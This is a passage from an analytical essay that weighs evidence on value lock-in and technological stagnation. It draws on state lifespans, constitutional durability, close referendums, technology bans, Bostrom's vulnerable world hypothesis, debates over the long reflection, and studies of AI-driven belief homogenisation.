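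There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the end dates in Kemp's larger database, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), cover everything from total collapse to a change of ruling family. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an ending, although most Romans presumably kept the same language, religion and landlords. Second, Kemp excluded thirty cases because their dates were disputed or because it wasn't clear that they were states. These included the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which each lasted roughly eleven hundred years. If the risk does fall for a few exceptional governments, leaving out some of the oldest would help to make that harder to detect.

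The effects of a state's actions can outlast the state, so counting only how long regimes last misses the purges that succeeded. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. It hasn't returned, even though the Papal States no longer exist. Most attempts to wipe out a belief probably fail. MacAskill also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants at the stake, but whose country was Protestant again within a few years of her death.

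### Constitutions

Value lock-in, as MacAskill describes it, involves a constitution that nobody can change. Ordinary constitutions tend to be short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 written constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they report that only half last more than nineteen years. That figure is a median, though it is often quoted as an average.

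They count a constitution as dead when someone replaces it without following its own rules for amendment, or formally suspends it. In their theory, an ambitious leader is usually responsible. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from winning another term in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. Wars and other crises make replacing a constitution more tempting. But a constitution can die without any change of regime. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, and its government stayed authoritarian through nearly all the changes. Chile's constitution, by contrast, was written by Pinochet's dictatorship in 1980 and survived the return to democracy, with many amendments.

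Constitutions seem to get somewhat safer with age. Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, reports that their risk of ending peaks at age fifteen, at about 27 per 1,000 each year, and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. He compares this with Norwegian marriages, where the risk of divorce peaked after six years. These rates don't quite fit the nineteen-year median, because if the risk never went above 2.7% a year, at least half of all constitutions would reach 25. The figures are therefore best treated as rough, though the pattern is still informative. Even at the lower rate of 2% a year, a fifty-year-old constitution has about a 13% chance of lasting another century.

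The fall in average risk also doesn't have to mean that any single constitution becomes safer. Suppose half of all constitutions are badly made and have a constant 5% risk of ending each year, while the other half have a constant 1% risk. The average risk starts at 3%. After fifty years it has halved to about 1.5%, because most of the badly made ones have gone. Figures like these therefore don't show that a new ruler would become secure just by staying in power.

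Being easy to change helps a constitution last. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached a hundred years, and Ginsburg and Melton credit the flexibility of Norway's for its survival since 1814. Many of the 900 are too young to have reached a hundred. Norway's constitution originally barred Jews from the kingdom, but parliament removed that clause in 1851. The document has lasted for more than two centuries partly because Norwegians could remove values they no longer held, which is close to the opposite of value lock-in.

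Elkins and colleagues predict that rigid constitutions will be short-lived, because people who can't change the rules from inside will discard them. They explain that this is possible because a constitution has no outside enforcer, whereas a court can enforce a contract between two firms. If a president breaks the constitution, citizens have to resist together, and each of them is safer keeping quiet unless the others join in. MacAskill's AGI, with its robot soldiers, is meant to be the outside enforcer. The short lives of rigid constitutions are therefore evidence about what happens when enforcement depends on people, and weaker evidence about what would happen if it depended on an AGI.

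### Laws that passed by a whisker

Individual laws last much longer. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to a referendum since 1900. He chose votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that gets 50.5% is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so any large difference in what happens afterwards probably comes from the result itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

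A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. A handful of votes therefore changed a policy's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, when supporters of failed measures tried again and won, and shrank much more slowly after that. Smaller samples of laws from Congress and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern.

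The study measures path-dependence directly. A law can last a hundred years even if the vote that passed it made no difference, since another legislature might have passed it anyway. Freitas-Groff estimates that winning a close referendum adds at least a hundred years, on average, to the time a policy is in force. People who compare the value of different campaigns had often assumed about five years.

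He thinks the results of these votes last mostly because people stop paying attention. Interest in an issue is unusually high around a vote and drops afterwards, and then nobody bothers to repeal the law or to pass the one that failed. Consistent with this, policies that had received a lot of news coverage, or that directly affected many people, persisted somewhat less. Voters don't seem to change their minds in favour of a law once they have it, and laws don't seem to create their own supporters.

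Applying this result to a ban on advanced AI or a world constitution would be risky, because neither would be easy to forget and people who lost money or freedom because of them would have a strong reason to keep raising the issue. The laws in the study also had the advantage that the United States and its legal system survived the whole period. Brazilians who narrowly won a vote in 1934 could not have counted on such stability. The result still gives accelerationists some support, since an obscure rule on, say, the licensing of data centres could stay in force for a century without anyone defending it.

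### Bans on technology

Governments and scientists have restrained particular technologies many times. A few famous cases show what tends to end a ban, but nobody could calculate a hazard rate from them.

The shortest was the pause on recombinant DNA, DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them. Seven months later, in February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules that matched the risk. The people who had asked for the pause ended it because they now had these rules to replace it. The American government loosened the rules over the following years as the feared accidents failed to happen.

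The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted far longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it in 1973 because of sonic booms. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so even a supersonic flight with no audible boom was illegal. In January 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no boom had reached the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and write a noise standard instead. The order couldn't repeal the rule by itself, so the ban remained until the FAA acted. By then it had lasted 52 years. Its original reason had weakened, a company wanted it gone, and according to the order it had made the United States less competitive.

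National bans on nuclear power have gone both ways:

- **Belgium** passed a law in 2003 to close its reactors and build no more. Its parliament repealed the law in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive and unreliable.
- **Italy** gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident. A later government tried to bring it back, but voters refused in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima. In 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to allow new reactors.
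- **Denmark** ruled out nuclear power in 1985. Its government announced a review of newer reactor designs in 2025.
- **Austria** voted in 1978 not to open a reactor it had already built, and has kept its ban. Australia has had a national ban since the late 1990s, and the party that promised to lift it lost the 2025 election.

Accidents started or renewed some of these bans, and an energy crisis helped to end one. Neighbours also affect how long a ban lasts, though not always in the way Mokyr's argument about rival states would suggest. Italy has long imported electricity from France, which generates most of its own from reactors. Italians could therefore ban nuclear plants at home and still use nuclear power, which made the ban easier to keep. Under a worldwide ban, no country could import nuclear power, so a shortage would put more pressure on the ban. But voters would also have no neighbouring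 country with working reactors to point to.

Human cloning is the best example of a restraint that has held. As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned baby. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned attempts to clone a person. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding, and the United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids human cloning. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that the technical barriers are falling.

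The nearly worldwide restraint on human cloning has lasted almost thirty years without a world government, which might worry an accelerationist. But hardly anyone wants a cloned child, the risk to the baby would be high, and a country that refuses to clone people doesn't fall behind its rivals. Supersonic travel and nuclear power, by contrast, had customers waiting, and AI has many more, so cloning is a poor guide to how long a ban on AI would hold.

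### Testing escape velocity

None of this rules out MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a regime uses ten secure years to secure twenty more, then forty, and so on. He gives no failure rate, but if each term had a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of completing twenty terms would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Those terms would add up to 10 × (2²⁰ − 1) years, or about 10.5 million, even though the first is an ordinary decade.

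A 5% chance of failure in every term is a very strong assumption, because the yearly risk has to halve with each term for as long as the regime exists. In the first term, 5% over ten years is about 0.5% a year, which happens to be about the lowest plateau that fits the premodern states. The twentieth term lasts more than five million years, so the same 5% is about one in a hundred million per year.

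If the yearly risk instead stayed at its initial level, the second term would have a 10% chance of failure, the third 19%, and the seventh, which lasts 640 years, about 96%. A regime with constant yearly risk and one with escape velocity are indistinguishable in their first ten years, but the first has about a 0.15% chance of surviving seven terms, while the second has a 70% chance.

The dispute is about whether the yearly risk of ending falls with age, and how fast. The premodern states don't support escape velocity, since their risk rose or stayed level. Constitutions come closer. In the doubling example, the yearly risk halves between age fifteen, in the second term, and age fifty, in the third. For constitutions it fell by about a quarter, and some or all of that may come from weak ones ending first. The close referendums show the clearest levelling off, but a dictator couldn't use people's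 forgetting about a law to stay in power.

A single risk that does not fall would also be enough to stop a regime from lasting indefinitely, just as one shared bug limits how long a file can survive, however many copies exist. If that risk stayed at 0.01% a year, the regime's half-life could not exceed about 6,900 years.

All this evidence comes from a world in which states have rivals and rulers die. Longtermists think AGI could remove two causes of earlier regimes' collapse, disloyal soldiers and the deaths of leaders, and Thiel thinks a world government would have no rivals to overthrow it. If they're right, the past hazard rates would no longer apply.

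When the causes of failure are separate and each is small, their yearly risks roughly add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's 0.5% yearly risk of failure comes from foreign conquest (0.3%), coups and succession crises (0.15%) and everything else (0.05%). A world government that eliminated conquest would cut the total to 0.2%, for a half-life of about 350 years. If loyal AI and immortal rulers then eliminated coups and succession crises, the half-life would be about 1,400 years. That's longer than almost any state has lasted so far, but for an even chance of lasting a million years, the remaining risk would have to fall by a further factor of about 700.

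We can't tell from the historical record whether that is possible, because nobody may have faced the remaining dangers yet. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the risk might fall without much deliberate effort if no new technology remained to be invented, people stopped dying, and AI systems could serve any set of values equally well. No past society has met any of those conditions. The record is therefore weak evidence against lock-in after AGI, but people who believe in lock-in also can't point to a past case in which the risk fell nearly far enough.

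### What a small chance of permanence is worth

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's model shows why longtermists care about lock-in even if it is unlikely. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), he considers someone who tries to move the world into a better long-run state. An unrelated event might later wipe out the difference, which he calls an "exogenous nullifying event". It could undo the good outcome, as when a later parliament repeals a law, or produce the same outcome without the original effort, as when a failed referendum passes on the second try.

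If such events have a constant chance r of happening each year, the chance that the effort still matters after t years is about e^(−rt). If the benefit is the same size every year, the expected total is about 1/r years of benefit, which is a hundred years at a 1% annual risk and a thousand at 0.1%. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction, so that the benefit in each year grows with the cube of time. The expected total is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so cutting the risk to a tenth makes the effort ten thousand times as valuable.

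Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty greatly affects the expected value. In the simpler case with a constant benefit, someone who has read the record above might be 99% sure that the risk is 1% a year, but leave a 1% chance that AGI or a world government will reduce it to one in a million. The likely case contributes about 99 years of expected benefit (0.99 × 100), and the unlikely one contributes 10,000 (0.01 × 1,000,000). About 99% of the expected value therefore comes from a possibility they give a 1% chance. The same calculation applies to harms, so a small chance of a permanent ban on new technology could outweigh the much more likely harm of a temporary one.

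Tarsney finds this uncomfortable and concludes that the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits, which many sensible people don't have. For those who do, evidence about fallen empires and repealed laws matters only if it makes permanence extremely improbable. In this example, it would have to lower the 1% chance to about one in ten thousand for the ordinary case to count as much.

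## Where do the two fears overlap?

Each camp also fears the outcome that most worries the other. Thiel counts totalitarian world government as an existential risk, and the philosophers who write about lock-in also write about permanent stagnation.

Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes has four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation, and "subsequent ruination", in which a civilisation matures well and later loses what it had. He would call the result of a regime with terrible values permanent stagnation if the regime banned new technology at today's level, but flawed realisation if it first developed all the technology it could and then made everyone miserable, even if its values were the same in both cases.

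MacAskill gives stagnation its own chapter in *What We Owe the Future*. Bostrom's definition is about what a stalled civilisation would never achieve, but MacAskill worries mainly that it might be destroyed while stalled. Some dangers, such as engineered diseases, are likely to arrive before good defences against them, and a civilisation that stopped inventing at that point would remain exposed. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who won't become safe by clinging to the same spot.

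Suppose, for illustration, that the world stagnated at a level where the risk of a fatal catastrophe was 0.1% a year. Its chance of surviving ten thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000. So even stagnation that would eventually have ended could do permanent damage, because a catastrophe could come first.

MacAskill thinks progress could stagnate mainly for the two reasons already discussed, harder ideas and fewer researchers. Stagnation would be inevitable only if nothing replaced the missing researchers, and AGI might, though Schliesser, on Crooked Timber, reads MacAskill as saying that it is inevitable. In the same book, MacAskill put the chance of AGI within fifty years at no lower than 10%, which still allows a large chance of stagnation. He has since come to expect AI to speed up research enormously, so he presumably now thinks this route to stagnation is less likely.

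Hanson rejects much of what MacAskill says about lock-in, but he writes on Overcoming Bias that he agrees preventing stagnation is worth a lot of effort.

### Why a freeze would preserve values

*AGI and Lock-in* expresses great confidence about million-year stability on Earth because such stability would be compatible with "complete stagnation". It adds that avoiding changes in values seems quite easy if a civilisation doesn't mind giving up growth and new technology.

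New technology can change a society's values directly. It also forces AI systems to keep learning, which could change the systems' own values. In a society that barely changed from year to year, AI systems would have little left to learn, and their supervisors could test them on nearly every situation they were likely to encounter.

Suppose each unforeseen situation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently changing a regime's values. If an inventive society meets fifty such situations a year, its values have a half-life of about 139 years. If a frozen society meets one a century, the half-life is nearly 700,000 years. The frozen society's values last longer because its AI faces fewer unforeseen situations, even though the AI is no more reliable.

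A freeze is therefore probably the easiest way to lock values in, at least for rulers who already control the world. They could do without some of the resets and consultations described earlier, and giving up growth might not bother them much. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society with AGI could be extremely rich, which would make stability more attractive to anyone whose wants are mostly satisfied. A ruler who wanted only comfort and obedience on Earth could halt growth at that point, but one who wanted temples around every star would first have to develop starships.

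### When values and technology come apart

Suppose the second ruler gets her starships. Loyal AI systems enforce her creed on every planet, while her engineers keep inventing and her economy doubles every year for a century. Her civilisation has locked in its values without stagnating. An accelerationist who judged a civilisation only by its growth would have to call this a success. Thiel presumably wouldn't, because he objects to tyranny as well as to slow progress.

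The reverse has happened on a smaller scale, with values changing while technology barely did. In 303 the Roman emperor Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians. In 380 Theodosius made Christianity the empire's official religion. Farming, building and transport had changed very little in those 77 years. Rome's technology wasn't frozen for good, but the case shows that people can change their values without much new technology. Under a regime that banned only invention, preachers or ambitious successors could still change the society's values.

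### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Thiel cites as an argument for global government. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people keep drawing and can't put a ball back.

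Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but one of Bostrom's examples imagines that they had been easy to make. Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes this alternative history, in which the physicist Leo Szilard realises that anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current. If they failed, civil wars might continue until nobody could assemble a bomb from the ruins. In an essay for the online magazine Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe explain that the danger would remain even then, because survivors would pass the knowledge on or rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics.

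Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, no one can reliably solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that someone would use a weapon that anyone could make. By "devastated" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This could fall well short of extinction.

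Besides a home-made weapon, a black ball could be a military technology that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable industrial process that ruins the environment for everyone. Policing individuals wouldn't help much with either, so Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive black balls would also require much stronger global governance. In his most extreme illustration of policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he calls, with evident irony, a "freedom tag". AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks dangerous.

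Thiel correctly describes the protection Bostrom thinks would be needed, but Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He writes that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, complains that critics often miss this. According to the commenter, Bostrom says that mass surveillance would be necessary only in a narrower case, such as a biological weapon that would let one malicious person kill billions.

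Bostrom also says that surveillance could help a despot and that, if a world government went badly wrong, no other state would be left to correct it. This is close to Thiel's own argument, so his summary of Bostrom makes the two men seem further apart than they are.

Bostrom's "if" doesn't fully answer Thiel, because Thiel is predicting what frightened people will accept, and they may not wait for proof that a black ball exists. The urn also gives Thiel a reason to expect the policing to last. If nobody can forget how to make the weapon, the police have to stay until somebody invents a defence, such as a vaccine against any engineered virus. But police who suppress dangerous biology might also suppress the research that would have produced the vaccine. The world could then be stuck on MacAskill's cliff, still exposed to the weapon and barred from developing the defence.

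Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look less predictable than it is, because researchers often have some idea of what they are about to make. He has long favoured speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. The better people can tell which technologies are dangerous before inventing them, the less they would need to watch everyone afterwards.

### Would a long reflection ever end?

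The long reflection proposed by Ord and MacAskill is meant to prevent value lock-in, but its critics think it could cause permanent stagnation. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three phases for humanity. People first get existential risk low and keep it low, then take their time to work out what they truly want, and only then set out to achieve it. Until then, they should avoid bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology. Ord suggests the reflection might last centuries or more. MacAskill has spoken of ten thousand years, and once of perhaps a million.

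The losses from such delays look small on a cosmic scale. By Ord's estimate of the yearly loss, waiting ten thousand years would lose about one part in 500,000 of the reachable universe, and waiting a million years about one part in 5,000. On these figures, the wait would be worthwhile if it even slightly improved what people did with the rest.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks this proposal rests on a mistaken view of how societies change. Most irreversible change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, so there is no bold step to postpone. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to something extremely hard to undo. Cars might be an example, since no one voted to rebuild cities around them. Hanson argues that authorities would have to intervene far more to prevent such change for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic,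 and that such a system would deserve the name "world government".

Hanson also doubts that the long reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal, and it might continue forever. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes, argues that humanity might need something like a global government just to eliminate existential risk, and that creating one would itself be a momentous and perhaps irreversible decision. The *Long reflection* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki makes much the same objection, and suggests that treating safety and reflection as separate stages may be a mistake.

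Ord shares some of this concern. He warns that running the world as a single country might increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity would be safer with only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. MacAskill wants political experiments and more cultural diversity during the reflection, so he doesn't seem to want a static world either.

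Defenders also say that the reflection would need to forbid only changes that nobody could reverse in principle. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on how much money and coordination people can muster, and that with enough of both they could undo almost anything except extinction. He has a point, but a fleet of self-replicating probes that has left for another galaxy is much harder to recall than a city's roads are to change. A reflection that banned only such probes would avoid most of Hanson's objection. It would still need someone able to stop every launch, which is one of the powers that a dominant institution would need for lock-in.

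Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries about how well people would think during a long reflection. Larks argues that people suffer for being wrong about the world in war, trade and engineering, as when a firm misjudges its customers and loses money. Without these pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shame everyone else. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at others' expense, which would give them a motive to produce moral arguments for their own side.

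Larks accepts that MacAskill's plan doesn't clearly prohibit growth, and argues only that later generations might naturally interpret it as requiring zero growth. The argument is also weaker for ethics than for engineering, because a country with appalling values can still win a war or dominate a market, whereas a badly engineered bridge falls down. Larks replies that practical work trains habits of careful thought, which people can apply to moral questions. That seems plausible, but it would justify keeping some engineers at work, not necessarily keeping the pressures of war.

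Larks's objection to one detail of MacAskill's plan is stronger. MacAskill suggests that free migration would give some evidence about which societies are better. But Larks points out that MacAskill's proposed limit on any country's population might force the most attractive countries to close their borders, and migration would then no longer show where people wanted to live. Larks would rather people reflected while the economy grew and humanity spread into space.

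A period of reflection could also become a lock-in without anyone intending it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) notes that if people make society stable before they have settled on their values, they may grow surer of those values over hundreds of years, so that lock-in happens gradually. This might look like the long reflection if all of humanity takes part, but it could also happen in a society where only a small group has power.

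On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, though he allows that more of it "probably" wouldn't hurt. He has also said he would prefer an unregulated future of competing brain emulations to an eternal long reflection. Many longtermists would find that future horrifying, so the dispute is partly about which values are worth protecting.

### Stagnation without a ruler

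*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that a freeze could happen by accident, without anyone enforcing it. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up beliefs from the models, and companies train new models on what those people write next. Qiu and colleagues think this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. The paper's subtitle is "Stagnation by Algorithm", and its examples of beliefs that might get stuck include geocentrism, a factual mistake, and support for slavery, a moral one.

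In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and reports a running estimate to one AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Everyone mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence again each round.

Whether this matters depends on

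(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means treating a report as being just as good as the other party claims, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The product is roughly the amount by which confidence grows or shrinks on each trip round the loop. At 0.9 the echo fades, and everyone eventually finds the right number. At 1.1 it grows by 10% a trip, or almost 14,000-fold in a hundred trips. Honest measurements accumulate much more slowly, so they can't correct an early error. Qiu and colleagues prove that above 1 the group is certain to miss the truth.

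With a hundred people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. That threshold seems low, but the researchers acknowledge that people may trust a source less when it represents more people. The result also depends on nobody noticing the double counting. People who check facts elsewhere, or AI that learns from something other than human opinion, would make this outcome less likely.

The researchers then ran a simulation with 100 simulated people, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Their opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but only summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up close together near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the two extreme positions. On whether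 Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The simulation shows that the loop can produce extreme agreement, but the "people" were language models instructed to consult the authority and update their opinions, and they never received any new evidence about the topics.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially those about morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo.

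They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. But the evidence was weaker when they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing. All six versions of that test pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant, and neither used the main measure.

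This is weak evidence of lock-in. The researchers say they don't know why variety dropped after the switches. A new version might, for instance, be better at certain jobs and attract more messages about them. People can also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs, and a year of data can't show that a change is permanent. The finding would matter more for technological stagnation if the same thing happened in science. Qiu and colleagues mention that researchers and peer reviewers could both rely on language models, and so entrench the models' biases, but they didn't test this.

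In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a different loop, in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values. Because the assistant learns from past behaviour, its picture of the user is always slightly out of date, and it pulls the user back towards that picture. Meanwhile, conditions change, and so do the values best suited to them.

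In the simplest version, the user moves a fraction w of the way towards the best-suited values at each step, and a fraction α towards the assistant's picture. The assistant updates that picture by a fraction λ of the distance to the user's current values. If conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up behind by

(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps.

With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps without any influence from the assistant, and it rises to 120 if α is 0.5. The user may not notice the lag, because the assistant still agrees with them, and so they go on trusting it.

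Tomašev and colleagues then let people's values affect their institutions. Users with outdated values now slow the institutions down, so society as a whole changes more slowly, which the researchers call the "double stagnation effect". If institutions respond to people as fast as people respond to conditions, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressure for change when the assistants have no influence, a third of that speed with the default settings, and a seventh with α at 0.5.

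Even at a seventh of the speed, change in this model never stops completely, so the result is a slowdown rather than permanent stagnation. The lock-in isn't permanent either. In one simulation, a sudden shock left strongly influenced users far from the best-suited values for the rest of a 150-step run, while weakly influenced users recovered quickly. But if conditions then stay fixed, the basic equations bring everyone to the new values in the end. With the other settings at their defaults, strongly influenced users eventually close half of the remaining gap about every 89 steps, compared with about 32 for weakly influenced users, so the run was too short to show a full recovery.

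The model contains no data about real people, and nobody in it is born or dies. It also assumes that society is always moving in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues admit that an assistant that held its users back might protect people's rights if conditions started to favour taking them away.

That is a problem for the proposed remedy, an assistant that pulls less strongly when its user falls behind. To build one, a company would have to decide when a person's values are out of date. If it made that decision for a billion users, it would have great influence over what they came to value.

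## Do both camps believe that this century's decisions are irreversible?

Only a few of them clearly do. Anyone who thinks this century's decisions are irreversible, and wants to act on that, has to accept four separate claims:

- Permanence: some states of society, once the world enters them, never end.
- Timing: the world could enter one of them this century.
- Choice: which one it enters, if any, is still open and depends on what people do.
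- Foresight: people can tell in advance which choices lead there.

People can accept some of these claims without the others. A Marxist who expects history to end in communism whatever anyone does accepts permanence but denies choice. Someone who accepts everything except foresight has good reason to worry but can't tell which laws to support. The doubts also compound, so a person who is 70% sure of permanence, and 70% sure of each further claim given the ones before it, should be only about 24% sure of all four (0.7⁴).

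The table compares nine writers, with the three who wrote *AGI and Lock-in* sharing a row. The evidence on Cowen is the thinnest. It comes from a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post about AI and existential risk, and from questions he asked Thiel in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Political Theology* (2024). He may not have believed every objection he raised as an interviewer.

| Writer and main text | Permanence | Timing | Choice | Foresight |
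|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, *The Precipice* | Yes | Yes, a one in six risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Yes | In part |
| MacAskill, Forethought essay | Nearly, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime | Yes, fairly likely | Yes | Yes, in expectation |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* | Feasible for millions of years, perhaps trillions | Possible after AGI arrives | Yes, almost any values could win | Describes the mechanism, not which present choices lead there |
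| Thiel, interviews | Nobody can reverse a world state, but catastrophe ends it | Plausible now, with no date | Yes | In part |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Does not say; expects stagnant societies to collapse | Does not say | Yes | Only that slowing AI costs lives |
| Verdon, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Does not say | Does not say | Over the pace | Does not say |
| Cowen, 2023 post and 2024 interview | Raises doubts | Does not say | Does not say | No |

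Ord and MacAskill come closest to accepting all four, though Ord has more doubts about foresight. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, notes that Ord opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, even though this seems an obvious safety measure, because miners and armies would probably use the same technology and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

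Of the four writers on the accelerationist side, only Thiel comes close to holding the full set of beliefs. He thinks people have a real choice, and that the technology for a world state already looks plausible. His view of foresight is unclear. He denies that the West's prospects are an empirical question, but he told Conversations with Tyler that people would have noticed the trouble with China much sooner if nobody had assured them that things would work out. Cowen was more consistently sceptical about foresight in his 2023 post, where he argued that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radically new technology, and that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change.

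Cowen and Thiel disagreed about permanence because they disagreed about whether history repeats itself. Cowen said that people who predicted the collapse of German liberalism in the 1920s were right, but that the same prediction in West Germany in 1948 would have been completely wrong. Since liberalism tends to come back, he asked, why shouldn't history be cyclical? Thiel answered that every moment happens only once. He prefers the Book of Daniel, whose four kingdoms never recur, to the Greek historian Thucydides, and he doesn't see how anyone could unlearn what people have discovered since 1900. His point about unlearning is a good reason to think nuclear weapons are here to stay, but a much weaker reason to think a government could be permanent, since the West Germans rebuilt a liberal state without unlearning anything.

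### The hinge of history

Longtermists have spent more time on a related question, whether this is the most influential time there will ever be. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work on future generations inspired many of them, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", but he hardly argued for this claim. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, mentions a single argument, from a talk Parfit gave in 2015. Parfit argued that the present is more critical than a time when people have spread to other planets, because an asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one.

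MacAskill thought Parfit's claim was probably false, at least in the version he tested. He calls a person influential if they can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of money or effort now. He chose this definition because it helps people who care about the far future decide whether to spend their money or invest it for their successors. At a 5% return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it today makes sense only if today's opportunities are extraordinarily good.

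On this definition, influence also requires knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer's choice of valley happened to shape all later history, he lived at a pivotal moment but wasn't influential, because he couldn't have known that it would.

MacAskill's main argument starts from how many people may live after us. If there will be a hundred trillion, and we know nothing else, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If people settle the galaxy, it's far lower. To raise that chance from one in a hundred million to one in ten, we'd need evidence about ten million times as likely if we are among them as if we aren't. For a medical trial that just reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three. MacAskill wrote in 2020 that the case for value lock-in consisted of informal arguments that few outsiders had examined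 closely.

He also finds the conclusion fishy. If a dealer seems to shuffle a pack but then deals every suit in perfect order, we should conclude that he didn't really shuffle. Likewise, if someone's reasoning implies that he lives at the most important moment ever, he should suspect the reasoning. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

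People using this argument would have rightly dismissed history's many false alarms, but they would also dismiss a true one. If anyone ever builds an AGI that locks in the world's values, the people alive at the time could use the same reasoning to conclude that they probably weren't living at a special time. So a low starting probability can't settle the question without evidence about AI itself.

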